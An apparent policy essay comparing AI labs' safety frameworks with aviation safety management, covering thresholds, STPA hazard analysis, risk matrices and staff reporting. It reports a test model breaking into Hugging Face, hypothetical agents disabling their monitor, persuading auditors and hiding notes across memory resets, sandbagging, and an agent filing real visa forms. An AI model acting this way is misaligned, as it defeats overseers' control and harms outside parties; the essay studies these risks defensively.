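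It is hard to tell how much of this the threshold caused. Around the same time, an unreleased model from another part of OpenAI's research broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing. OpenAI cites both events as reasons for slowing down. It also let some Astra training continue in environments that met its new security requirements. Whether a partial pause satisfied the rule to "halt further development" depends on when OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI was the judge of that. Still, the threshold, written more than a year earlier, gave staff a reason to stop and gave others a public standard for assessing what they did.

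The Hugging Face break-in poses a harder problem for frameworks in general. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring was not running on the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what the model could do. When safeguards depend on an estimate of a model's ability, a low estimate can leave the model without them. An SMS would have given OpenAI a reason to examine the test environment itself as a possible hazard, though it would not have guaranteed a better estimate of the model's ability, since the same people might have made it.

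OpenAI has since moved towards controls at each stage of a model's life. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes sandboxes for research, close monitoring of internal use and protection against misuse after release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that it should require structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. It hopes these documents will eventually amount to full safety cases, but acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

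Anthropic has paused model releases, although it had not firmly promised to do so. In November it announced that it had activated part of its safety policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. At the end of the month it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues for slowing development and calls halting it infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A lab that pauses general release can still train models and use them internally.

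Some of these promises may now have legal force. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers internal deployment, and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. But it is unclear what counts as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Developers can also show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework.

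Anthropic and OpenAI address these laws in documents separate from their main safety frameworks. OpenAI's is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models it has released and, for some risks, models it uses internally. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. A regulator may therefore find it easier to enforce the compliance document than the better-known policy that contains the thresholds.

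### What each approach lacks

The table sets the four SMS components beside the closest parts of the frameworks.

| SMS component | Closest match in the frameworks | What an SMS adds |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Named decision-makers at Anthropic and OpenAI | One executive who controls money and staff |
| Safety risk management | Thresholds, model tests, safeguards | Hazard search after any significant change |
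| Safety assurance | Risk Reports, repeated model tests | Routine checks on everyday work |
| Safety promotion | Some staff access to findings | Training, and reasons for changes |

Unlike an SMS, the frameworks set thresholds, which each lab publishes before any model reaches them. The American SMS rule does not specify when a company must stop work. Aviation can manage without such a threshold because certification keeps unapproved aircraft on the ground. The labs have no equivalent to certification. They are also preparing for abilities that do not yet exist, so there may be no small incidents to learn from before a large one.

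The other is public reporting. Anyone can read the unredacted parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports and dispute their arguments, whereas passengers cannot read an airline's risk assessments.

Publishing a threshold in advance is less useful if the company keeps changing it. Anthropic changed its definition of automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and changed its threshold for new biological weapons in May. The research threshold is especially hard to define precisely. A model crosses it if it could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the speed would produce two years' gains in one year, or an 81-fold gain.

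In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not count steady progress as crossing the threshold if AI was only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might well continue without accelerating, and it says the threshold has been difficult to define. These are sensible grounds for a revision. But a company that revises a threshold as its models get closer to it will always be suspected of doing so to suit itself, and readers have only its published reasons to judge by.

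An SMS includes an open-ended search for hazards, which the frameworks mostly lack. OpenAI keeps a second list of abilities that it is studying but does not yet track fully. One is *sandbagging*, in which a model performs differently in safety tests than in real use. Anthropic has to explain in each Risk Report how it chose which threats to assess. These measures make the lists easier to extend, but staff still look mainly for what is on them. The model in the opening example, which used a colleague's password, might not fit any category until somebody created one.

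The frameworks also cover little of a lab's ordinary work, such as granting permissions, setting up test environments and handing a project from one team to another. As it prepares for automated research, Anthropic plans to narrow this gap by collecting logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. This would closely resemble an airline's analysis of flight recordings, though it would miss hazards that the logs don't record.

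### How outsiders have graded them

Two groups have tried to score the labs' policies. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the whole process. Many of the criteria come from aviation, nuclear power and finance, so the study is a fairly direct test of how much the labs have borrowed from older industries.

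The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so the labs could do much better just by copying one another.

Companies had the most to gain from copying each other in governance, where the median score was 20% and a company that combined the best existing practices would score 75%. In risk analysis, such a company would score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can follow established models from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed. If so, a lab that wanted to build an SMS could start with its organisation without waiting for those methods to improve. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks, which is where a framework and an SMS differ most.

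These scores are for documents, and a lab might do more or less than it writes down. The researchers also mainly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The benchmark is SaferAI's own, taken from the risk management proposal by Campos, Papadatos and others described earlier, and Campos and Papadatos also co-wrote the study. A low score therefore partly measures how far a company's approach is from the one SaferAI prefers. The study also predates the 2026 revisions. Anthropic's Risk Reports might raise its score and its weaker pause commitment might lower it, so the 34% is a poor guide to the current policy.

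The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index grades AI companies on their conduct as well as their documents. Its staff collected evidence from public material and a company survey on 37 indicators for nine companies, and seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas. Overall, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta received a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For safety frameworks alone, the top three received a B−, a C+ and a C. No company got more than a D+ for its plans to prevent a catastrophe that threatens humanity's survival.

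The overall grades are averages of expert opinion, and each expert chose how much weight to give the evidence. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey. The indicators include a company's willingness to answer it and its endorsement of an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, so part of the grade reflects how far a company cooperates with campaigners. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before Anthropic's latest revision and OpenAI's pauses over the summer.

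Both studies ranked Anthropic first and found that even the leading labs fell short. Their agreement on safety frameworks adds less confidence than it would if they were fully independent, because the Institute's four indicators on that subject have the same names as SaferAI's four categories. Neither group could observe a lab at work. Outside evaluators have only recently begun working inside Anthropic, as Amodei reports, and inside OpenAI, which announced its pilot in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

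## How would a lab find hazards and decide which risks to accept?

In an SMS, a risk assessment usually begins with a planned change, so a lab that adopted an SMS would not wait for a model to approach a threshold before assessing risk. It would go through safety risk management far more often than its framework requires, much of the time for fairly ordinary work.

### What starts the process

The planned changes listed in Part 5 all have equivalents in a lab. A new training run would be a new system. Giving a model already in use another tool or permission, or opening an internal model to more teams, would revise an existing system. A different way of reviewing AI-written code would be a new procedure.

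Labs already do something like this before their largest projects. While OpenAI kept its biggest run on hold in August 2026, it used smaller-scale training and tests to study how its models behaved and to check its safeguards. It is less clear that smaller changes get the same attention. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers some internal use, but only for risks that come from circumventing oversight.

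A lab edits its software too often to formally assess every edit. It would need a quick screen, such as asking whether an edit gives a model new access or weakens a check on the model, and most edits would pass in seconds.

### Describing the system

Suppose a lab's engineers use an AI agent to write code for the shared training infrastructure, the software and computers on which the lab trains all its models. The agent proposes changes and an engineer puts them into service. The engineers can't keep up, so the infrastructure team wants to give the agent write access so that it can make changes directly. The screen catches this new permission because it removes a human check, even though the agent is the same and no model has crossed a threshold.

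The team starts by describing the system under the headings in the eCFR. Most of this is quick to write, but the interfaces with other systems take longer. While describing them, the team discovers that the program that monitors the agent reads its settings from the same code repository that the agent will soon be able to edit. Nobody planned this, and nobody had a reason to notice it while an engineer was approving every change.

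The team's first hazard is that the agent can change the settings of its own monitor. The second is that the agent can edit code that many training runs share, so one mistake could ruin several weeks of work. The third is that it can edit the code that scores models during training, so a bad change could teach the next model unintended behaviour.

### Searching for hazards with STPA

A list like this depends heavily on who draws it up. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that the labs' frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but do not describe a systematic method for finding hazards. STPA, or Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, is one such method. Nancy Leveson, the engineer whose work on accidents came up earlier, co-wrote its handbook, and companies use it in aviation, rail and car making.

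Analysts using STPA first list the losses they want to avoid and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then map everyone and everything that gives commands in the system, including people, teams, programs and AI agents, and mark what feedback each one gets. For each command, they ask whether it could be dangerous to leave it out, give it wrongly, give it at the wrong time, or let it run for too long or too short a time. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could happen.

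Mylius tried this on a system much like the coding agent. In that system, an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness runs experiments inside an AI company, reads and writes files in a code repository, and can browse the web. The worry is that it will smuggle out secret code. The safeguards include a weaker but trusted model that checks the agent's work, a human auditor, regular resets of the agent's memory, and a team that can shut it down. The starting list had 18 hazards. Mylius followed one, the agent sending sensitive data to outsiders, and traced four unsafe commands back to possible causes.

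Only one of the four scenarios, in which a bug makes the memory reset fail, involves a broken component. In another, the team detects an attempted theft but delays the shutdown because research leaders want an important project finished and the security staff lack the authority to overrule them. In a third, the agent persuades the human auditor to approve suspicious work. In the fourth, the agent makes small edits to files it is allowed to use, leaving itself notes that survive the memory resets.

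These findings are useful, especially the delayed shutdown, which a team focused on the model's abilities could easily overlook. But they are weak evidence that STPA works better than a workshop. Mylius says only that unstructured methods "may" miss such causes, and compares the results with an earlier sketch of a safety case for the same system, which was not meant to be exhaustive. A fairer test would give an STPA team and a group of experts the same system and the same amount of time, then compare their lists. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might find the same problems.

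The workload appears manageable. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an existing service, and Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement has the same hindsight problem as the FAA's benefit estimates. Five months is a long time at a lab, although Mylius expects teams could reuse much of an analysis and hand some of the work to AI.

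Asking the four questions about the coding agent soon reveals another hazard. If an engineer revokes the agent's write access when it is halfway through a change, the unfinished change may leave the shared code in a state that nobody has tested.

### Rating the risks

Aircraft certification has a clear rule for comparing risks. The worse a failure would be, the rarer it has to be, and FAA guidance gives numerical limits. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments*, a 2024 rule, standardised the criteria for assessing these risks across an airliner's systems, including flight controls and engines.

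| Effect of the failure | Required average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor | No fixed limit; may exceed 1 in 100,000 |
| Major | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Below 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic (several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft) | Below 1 in 1 billion |

Manufacturers must ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. They must also remove, as far as practical, serious failures that could go undetected until another fault makes them catastrophic. One example would be a monitor that stops working without anyone noticing.

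For everyday decisions, companies commonly use a rougher tool called a risk matrix, which has severity on one side and likelihood on the other. The matrix is also a convenient place to record which managers may accept which risks. In the illustrative matrix below, "Nobody" means that the lab must add controls or drop the change.

| Severity | Monthly | Yearly | Every 10 years | Every 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
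| Minor: a few hours' work lost | Director | Team lead | Team lead | Team lead |
| Major: a training run ruined | Nobody | Director | Team lead | Team lead |
| Hazardous: a model or safeguard altered unnoticed | Nobody | Nobody | Accountable executive | Director |
| Catastrophic: many deaths outside the lab | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The bottom row is strict because the columns are coarse. Once in 100 years is roughly once in a million hours, which is more than a thousand times as often as the FAA allows a catastrophic failure. A lab that wanted to accept a catastrophic risk would need columns for much rarer events, and evidence to justify using them.

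The coding agent's ratings, also illustrative, show how uneven that evidence can be. Suppose engineers have checked the agent's last 20,000 proposed changes and found five that would have ruined a training run. The agent makes 50,000 changes a year, so without an engineer's review the lab should expect about 12 ruined runs a year, or one a month. This reasonable estimate from the lab's own records puts the risk in the "Major" row and the "Monthly" column, where nobody may accept it.

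The likelihood that the agent will switch off its monitor is much harder to estimate. Suppose the lab gives the agent 1,000 test tasks in which it could edit the monitor's settings, and it never does. Even if the true rate were 0.3%, the lab would still get this result about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). At 50,000 changes a year, that rate would mean 150 incidents annually. To show with the same confidence that the agent would do this no more than once a year, the lab would need about 150,000 clean tests. Even those would help only if the agent behaved the same way in tests as in real work.

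The team's estimates of "yearly" for this risk and once in ten years for the damaged scoring code are both guesses, and labs have almost no history of such events to check them against. The record should mark them as guesses. Otherwise a director who sees the matrix six months later may assume they rest on the same kind of evidence as the estimate for ruined training runs.

In the late 1970s, aviation certification specialists realised that the statistics they used for worn or broken parts could not predict failures caused by mistakes in a program's design. The FAA therefore recommended methods that did not depend on a failure rate. Developers now have to work more rigorously on software whose failure would do more harm, with five levels of rigour from A to E. When a lab has no good estimate of how likely a harm is, it could likewise base the amount of review on severity alone.

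### How much risk is too much?

The matrix contains the lab's risk tolerance, but somebody still has to decide where the "Nobody" cells begin. Campos and colleagues think regulators should decide this through a democratic process, as the FAA does for aircraft. Until that happens, they think each lab should consult the public, publish its own tolerance, and explain any large departure from what other industries accept. They argue that a lab that publishes no tolerance still has one, because its choice of safeguards implies a level of risk, but outsiders can't tell what that level is.

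Ideally, they would state the tolerance as probability multiplied by severity over a given period. For harms that are hard to measure, they would allow a scenario with a probability attached. Their example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, which illustrates the format and is not a recommended limit. It would permit about one such event every ten years, while the FAA's standard for a catastrophic failure works out to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

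A tolerance of this kind is too abstract for daily use, so Campos and colleagues translate it into pairs of measurements. A *key risk indicator* measures something that makes harm more likely, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A *key control indicator* measures how well the safeguards work, such as the share of harmful requests they block. When the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach a matching level. If it can't, the lab must pause development until it can.

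Suppose a lab will tolerate its model contributing to one serious cyberattack every ten years, and estimates that without safeguards the model would contribute to two a year. The safeguards then have to stop 95% of them. A more capable model that would contribute to ten a year needs safeguards that stop 99%. Any two of the lab's tolerance, the model's capability and the strength of the safeguards determine the third. Campos and colleagues note that labs have few safeguards against the gravest risks. In practice, a lab can most easily vary how capable it allows its models to become.

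The difficult part is estimating the number of attacks from a test score. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts in several rounds. A lab might ask them which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large American company rose by ten percentage points. The lab would then build a test from those tasks. The resulting threshold is still based on expert opinion, which its apparent precision may hide. But a written estimate, unlike a general assurance that the safeguards are adequate, gives critics something specific to dispute.

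The same approach suits the coding agent. The lab might measure how often the agent edits files outside its task, and what share of planted bad edits the monitor catches. If the agent edits outside files in more than one in 1,000 tasks, the monitor must catch at least 99% of the planted edits, or the agent loses its write access. The team can work all this out before giving the agent write access, as Campos and colleagues want labs to do most of their risk modelling before the final training run.

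### Adding controls and accepting the rest

Safety engineers try to eliminate a hazard before they try to reduce the risk from it. The infrastructure team can do this by moving the monitor's settings to a repository that the agent cannot edit. If the permissions work, it no longer matters much whether the agent would have changed the settings once a year or 150 times. The lab can also test permissions far more easily than an agent's intentions.

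The other hazards are harder to remove. The team decides that an engineer must still approve any change to the scoring code. Other changes will go first to a small trial run, and the system will undo them if the trial fails. The system will also undo any unfinished change when an engineer revokes the agent's access. The team estimates that these controls will reduce ruined training runs from one a month to one a year, and a director accepts the remaining risk.

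The accountable executive decides whether to accept the risk of giving the agent access to the scoring code, because the team can't show that its controls have made the harm rarer than once in ten years. An engineer could miss a subtle change, particularly when approving dozens a day. The executive might accept the risk or decide that the agent should have no access to the code. Either way, a named person makes the decision knowing that the likelihood is a guess.

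*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of AI safety cases by researchers at the University of York, points out that if human extinction counts as infinitely severe, any chance of it, however small, is an infinite risk, and no system could ever pass. The paper turns to the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the owner of a risk can stop adding controls when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This works well for ruined training runs but is less helpful for extinction, because hardly any cost would be disproportionate to preventing it. A lab would still need some other way to decide whether to proceed.

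The team then records the hazards, ratings, controls and decisions. Part 5 requires a company to keep such records for as long as the control remains relevant to the operation. Safety engineers often use a *hazard log*, a running list of what the company has done about each hazard and what it still has to do. The lab should also record in its log when each decision expires. If the lab replaces the model behind the agent, the old test results are for a different model, so the team has to assess the permission again.

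### Where safety cases fit

The team could turn this work into a safety case, an argument that the agent is safe enough to have write access to the training infrastructure. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal, uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. A lab therefore cannot tell whether its safety case succeeds until it has set a risk tolerance.

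A safety case is an argument that one system is safe enough for one use. Its main claim might be that the agent cannot switch off its monitor, with the separate repository and the tests of the agent's permissions as evidence. Three months later, an engineer who has never read the document moves the settings back to make maintenance easier. The document is still as persuasive, but its main claim is now false. An SMS keeps the argument true as people change the system, and here it gives the lab two chances to notice the problem. Moving the settings weakens a check on a model, so it should prompt a new assessment, and a routine audit should find that the agent can once again edit the settings.

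OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on safety documents for reinforcement learning runs include some steps for finding hazards and some for deciding which risks to accept. According to 卜's Chinese-language summary of the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documents must cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and assessing the risk separately, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

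Other parts of the guidelines apply after a run has begun. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case, OpenAI must immediately activate a plan to pause every affected run. This is very close to the SMS loop, in which a failed control sends the company back to risk management. But the safety case requirement applies to training runs, so it would not cover the coding agent's new permission. The vetoes also have no set threshold for unacceptable risk, so two reviewers could apply quite different standards. OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them.

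Feakins and colleagues think that most work on AI safety cases has taken the name from older industries and left out much of the method. In those industries, engineers begin a safety case early in development and keep revising it until the system is retired. AI safety cases are mostly written for a model's release and rest on tests that found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, and for which tests are only one part of the safety argument. They want an AI safety case to cover earlier decisions too, such as what goes into a model's training data. Otherwise, they warn, the safety case may become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do.

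OpenAI's guidelines meet part of this objection by requiring the argument before training starts or continues. The dissent report also addresses a complaint from the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, whom Feakins and colleagues cite. He argues that writing a safety case harms a developer's thinking and that the effort would be better spent collecting evidence. But Feakins and colleagues also dislike dividing a safety case into stages, because decisions at one stage affect the others, and a document for each training run could have that weakness.

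The comparison with engines is a little unfair to the labs. Engineers know a lot about which design choices keep an engine from failing, but labs know much less about which training choices produce a trustworthy model, so they have to rely more on tests. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of the older industries' quantitative methods may not work for AI, and that AI lacks the established standards that engineers elsewhere use to set safety requirements. Their argument is stronger for the systems around a model, which labs design using ordinary engineering. For the coding agent, moving the monitor's settings out of its reach did more to justify the new permission than 1,000 clean tests.

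## How would staff report hazards and near misses?

A planned change gives a team a set time to look for hazards, as it did with the coding agent. Other hazards turn up during ordinary work, and the first to notice them is often someone whose mistake helped cause them. Aviation has spent fifty years finding ways to get that person to report them.

### NASA's reporting system

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had a narrow escape while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. In December, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching the same airport, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA's *CALLBACK*, a safety newsletter, the accident led the FAA to look for a way to collect such information and share it quickly across the industry.

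The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 but recognised that pilots would be less likely to trust it because the FAA also punishes those who break its rules. It therefore asked NASA to act as a third party, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA, which cannot fine anyone or suspend a licence, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the system works. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone crews can report an unsafe event or a situation that looks hazardous. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. If the hazard needs attention, they send an alert, without the reporter's name, to an organisation that can deal with it. They combine reports about the same event and sometimes telephone a reporter to clarify a detail. NASA then sends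 back the strip of the form with the reporter's name, removes anything else that could identify the person, and destroys the original report. Reports the analysts have studied in full go into a public database.

The system is confidential but not anonymous, because NASA knows who the reporter is for long enough to ask questions. The reporter can also use the returned strip as proof of having filed a report.

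Pilots may need that proof because the FAA waives the fine or suspension for some violations if the pilot reports them, though it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. To qualify, the violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime or an accident, or shown that the pilot lacked the necessary competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The pilot must also have sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned about it.

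A separate regulation, quoted by NASA (2021), bars the FAA from using the reports themselves in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. NASA tells people not to send it reports about accidents or crimes, and forwards any it receives to the relevant agency with the names still attached.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. In 2023 it received 106,087, or 8,841 a month. The yearly total was between about 90,000 and 108,000 in the decade to 2023, apart from a dip in 2020 and 2021.

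These numbers show that people use the system, but not how often things go wrong. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* notes that NASA does not verify the reports, and people choose which events to write about. A hundred reports of a confusing runway sign are good evidence that the sign confuses pilots, but they can't show what share of pilots it confuses. NASA also can't order repairs, so others must act on its alerts.

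### Programmes inside airlines

Many airlines also have an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), set up by agreement between the company, the FAA and usually a union. One representative of each sits on a committee that reviews employees' reports. The committee decides by consensus whether the programme covers a report and how to address the problem, such as by retraining a pilot or rewriting a checklist. If the committee accepts a report, the employee generally avoids both FAA penalties and company discipline. The programme does not cover reports involving crimes, drug or alcohol use, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety.

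Each member of the committee contributes something the others can't. The company can change its procedures, the regulator can promise not to punish employees who report, and the union gives employees a reason to trust that both will follow through. Because the committee works by consensus, no manager can decide alone that an embarrassing report falls outside the programme.

The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs such a programme for charter operators. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, according to AIN (2025), an aviation news service, and the rule violations among them fell from six to none. Flying might have become safer, or bad winter weather might have raised the January figure. The foundation warned that employees might instead be participating less, which AIN thought could be more likely because reporting elsewhere remained high. The programme ended the year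 with 2,079 reports about 1,458 events. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the foundation called the year's decline an encouraging sign but promised to watch for "Reporting Fatigue". A lab that treated a fall in reports as a success could also mistake lower participation for better safety, especially if managers' bonuses depended on the number.

The basic design can work outside aviation, as NASA has also acted as the independent third party for a railway reporting system. But an AI version would need a host that labs trusted with details of unreleased models and that staff trusted to keep their identities secret. Removing names would also protect lab staff less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots fly into Los Angeles, but perhaps four engineers know how a particular test environment works, so their manager could guess who wrote a report.

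Labs would also have less to offer staff in return for reporting. A pilot who drifts off an assigned altitude has a selfish reason to report it, because doing so may save their licence, but AI engineers have no licence to lose. They are more likely to worry about annoying colleagues, delaying a launch or looking careless, and no regulator can protect them from those consequences. A lab would have to rely more on showing staff that reports lead to repairs. It could still copy the joint committee, with an elected staff member replacing the union representative and perhaps one of the outside evaluators now working inside labs replacing the FAA.

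### Where a just culture draws the line

Under European Union aviation law, a just culture protects people from punishment for honest mistakes if their actions were in keeping with their training and experience, but it does not protect those responsible for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

Suppose an engineer at a lab misreads a configuration file and leaves a test environment connected to the internet. Punishing this honest mistake would mainly teach other engineers to keep quiet. Now suppose another engineer knows that a training run must have a monitor but switches it off to meet a deadline. Reporting this deliberate violation afterwards would not excuse it.

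Many cases are harder to classify. Suppose the lab requires a second person to check the network settings of every test environment, but the queue for checks is three days long and the whole team has stopped waiting. An engineer who skips the check has broken a rule on purpose. Safety specialists often ask whether a competent colleague in the same position would have done the same thing, and here the whole team already does. Firing the engineer wouldn't shorten the queue. The lab should find more people to do the checks, or automate them, before it starts disciplining those who skip them.

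The FAA's waiver is stricter than this principle, because it excludes accidents. Two pilots can make the same mistake and be treated differently because one was unlucky enough to have an accident. A lab could judge people only by what they did and ignore the outcome, but it would find this hardest after a serious incident, when outsiders want to see someone punished. It would therefore need to write the rule in advance and have someone other than the manager whose project the report delays decide whether to punish.

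None of this applies to the model, because a lab can retrain or withdraw a model that misbehaves without discouraging anybody from reporting. But a report about a model is often also a report about a colleague, since someone usually set up the model's task or gave it access.

### Reporting a breach and reporting a hazard

A lab can ask staff to report only rule breaches, or anything that looks unsafe. The broader request also covers hazards that break no rule. A 2023 NASA alert, for example, concerned markings and signs on a taxiway at Los Angeles International Airport. The airport replied that the area met the standards but that the markings might be hard to make out in bad weather, so it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge.

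The best-documented reporting channel at an AI lab is for breaches of safety policy. Anthropic's *RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy* covers suspected failures to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the safety framework described earlier. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, a commercial reporting tool. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the RSP, and the board receives quarterly updates. Anthropic wrote the policy for its employees and board members, but AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, has analysed it and thinks research partners and outside evaluators can use the channel too.

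AIWI stresses that this is not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic covers other misconduct and violations of law in separate policies, which were not public when AIWI wrote its analysis. This narrow scope is reasonable for a channel meant to enforce one policy. But an engineer has to connect a worry to a particular RSP commitment before using the channel, and the RSP is mainly about catastrophic risks.

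Anthropic's account of its voluntary commitments lists two other routes for employees: an emergency system for incidents in which someone may be using its services to cause harm, and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. Suppose an engineer notices that a practice website sometimes fails to load during tests, and that the model being tested can reach the real internet. The table shows how the company's three routes and the one California law requires would probably handle that observation.

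| Route | What it is for | Would it suit this hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| Noncompliance channel | Suspected breaches of the RSP | Only if the test setup broke a commitment |
| Emergency system | Potentially harmful uses of Anthropic's services | Probably not before an incident |
| General forum | Suggestions for improving safety | Yes |
| California's required process | Catastrophic danger or breaches of the state's AI law | Almost certainly not |

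The general forum is therefore the closest thing to an airline's hazard reporting system. Its value depends on whether someone must assess each post, how soon, and whether the author gets an answer. Staff may also find it awkward to admit a mistake in a forum where colleagues can read every post.

OpenAI also ties reporting to its rules. Its Preparedness Framework refers employees to a Raising Concerns Policy if they suspect a violation or have concerns about how the company is implementing the framework. Concerns about implementation can include more than violations, but they are still about the framework.

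Labs would also need to let contractors report. Anthropic acknowledged in a Risk Report, covered by The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, that it had not considered its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with its models, as a source of risk. It thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but changed its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. It learned of another failure on the same platforms from an outside tip. Contractors use these platforms every day, so they might notice a missing filter before the lab's own staff do.

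An open channel could fill up with trivial reports. Anthropic has had this problem with automated warnings. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments, or sets of tasks, faster than it could vet them, and people had to judge each one that the monitors flagged. Some reviewers dismissed real problems as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

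To handle the volume of reports, NASA gives each one a basic classification and analyses only some in full. A lab could do the same, and require a second person to agree before anyone closes a report. The lab should also tell the reporter what it decided and why, because people who get no answer have little reason to report again. Members of the working group that wanted to move the helicopter route in Washington never received an explanation.

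### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

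If an employee sues and shows that their report probably contributed to a punishment, the company must prove, to a higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also have an internal process for anonymous reports. They must update the reporter every month and inform officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any whom the report accuses.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains test websites or a contractor who rates a model's answers might fall outside that group. Other California laws protect employees more generally when they report illegal conduct, but a hazard such as a web page that fails to load is not illegal conduct.

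An employee who alleges wrongdoing usually accuses someone powerful and may be in conflict with the company from then on, so the law demands reasonable grounds and offers a remedy in court. An employee who reports a hazard needs only to have noticed something odd. Requiring reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe would stop nearly every useful report. A court remedy also comes too late to encourage routine reporting, because few people would mention a small problem if they expected to need a lawyer afterwards.

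A hazard channel can't replace whistleblower protection. The company runs the channel, so the channel is of little use when senior managers know about a danger and have chosen to ignore it. Some staff at the FAA's Air Traffic Organization feared retaliation even though their employer had an established safety management system. A lab needs a quick way to report an unreliable test and a protected way to report an executive who conceals the results. If it offers only the protected one, most of its near misses will go unreported.

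### Twenty visa applications

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents that a hazard report might have interrupted. According to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026), one of the company's less advanced models was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, or the model closed it, the model went to the real State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The State Department processed none of them and confirmed that its systems were not compromised.

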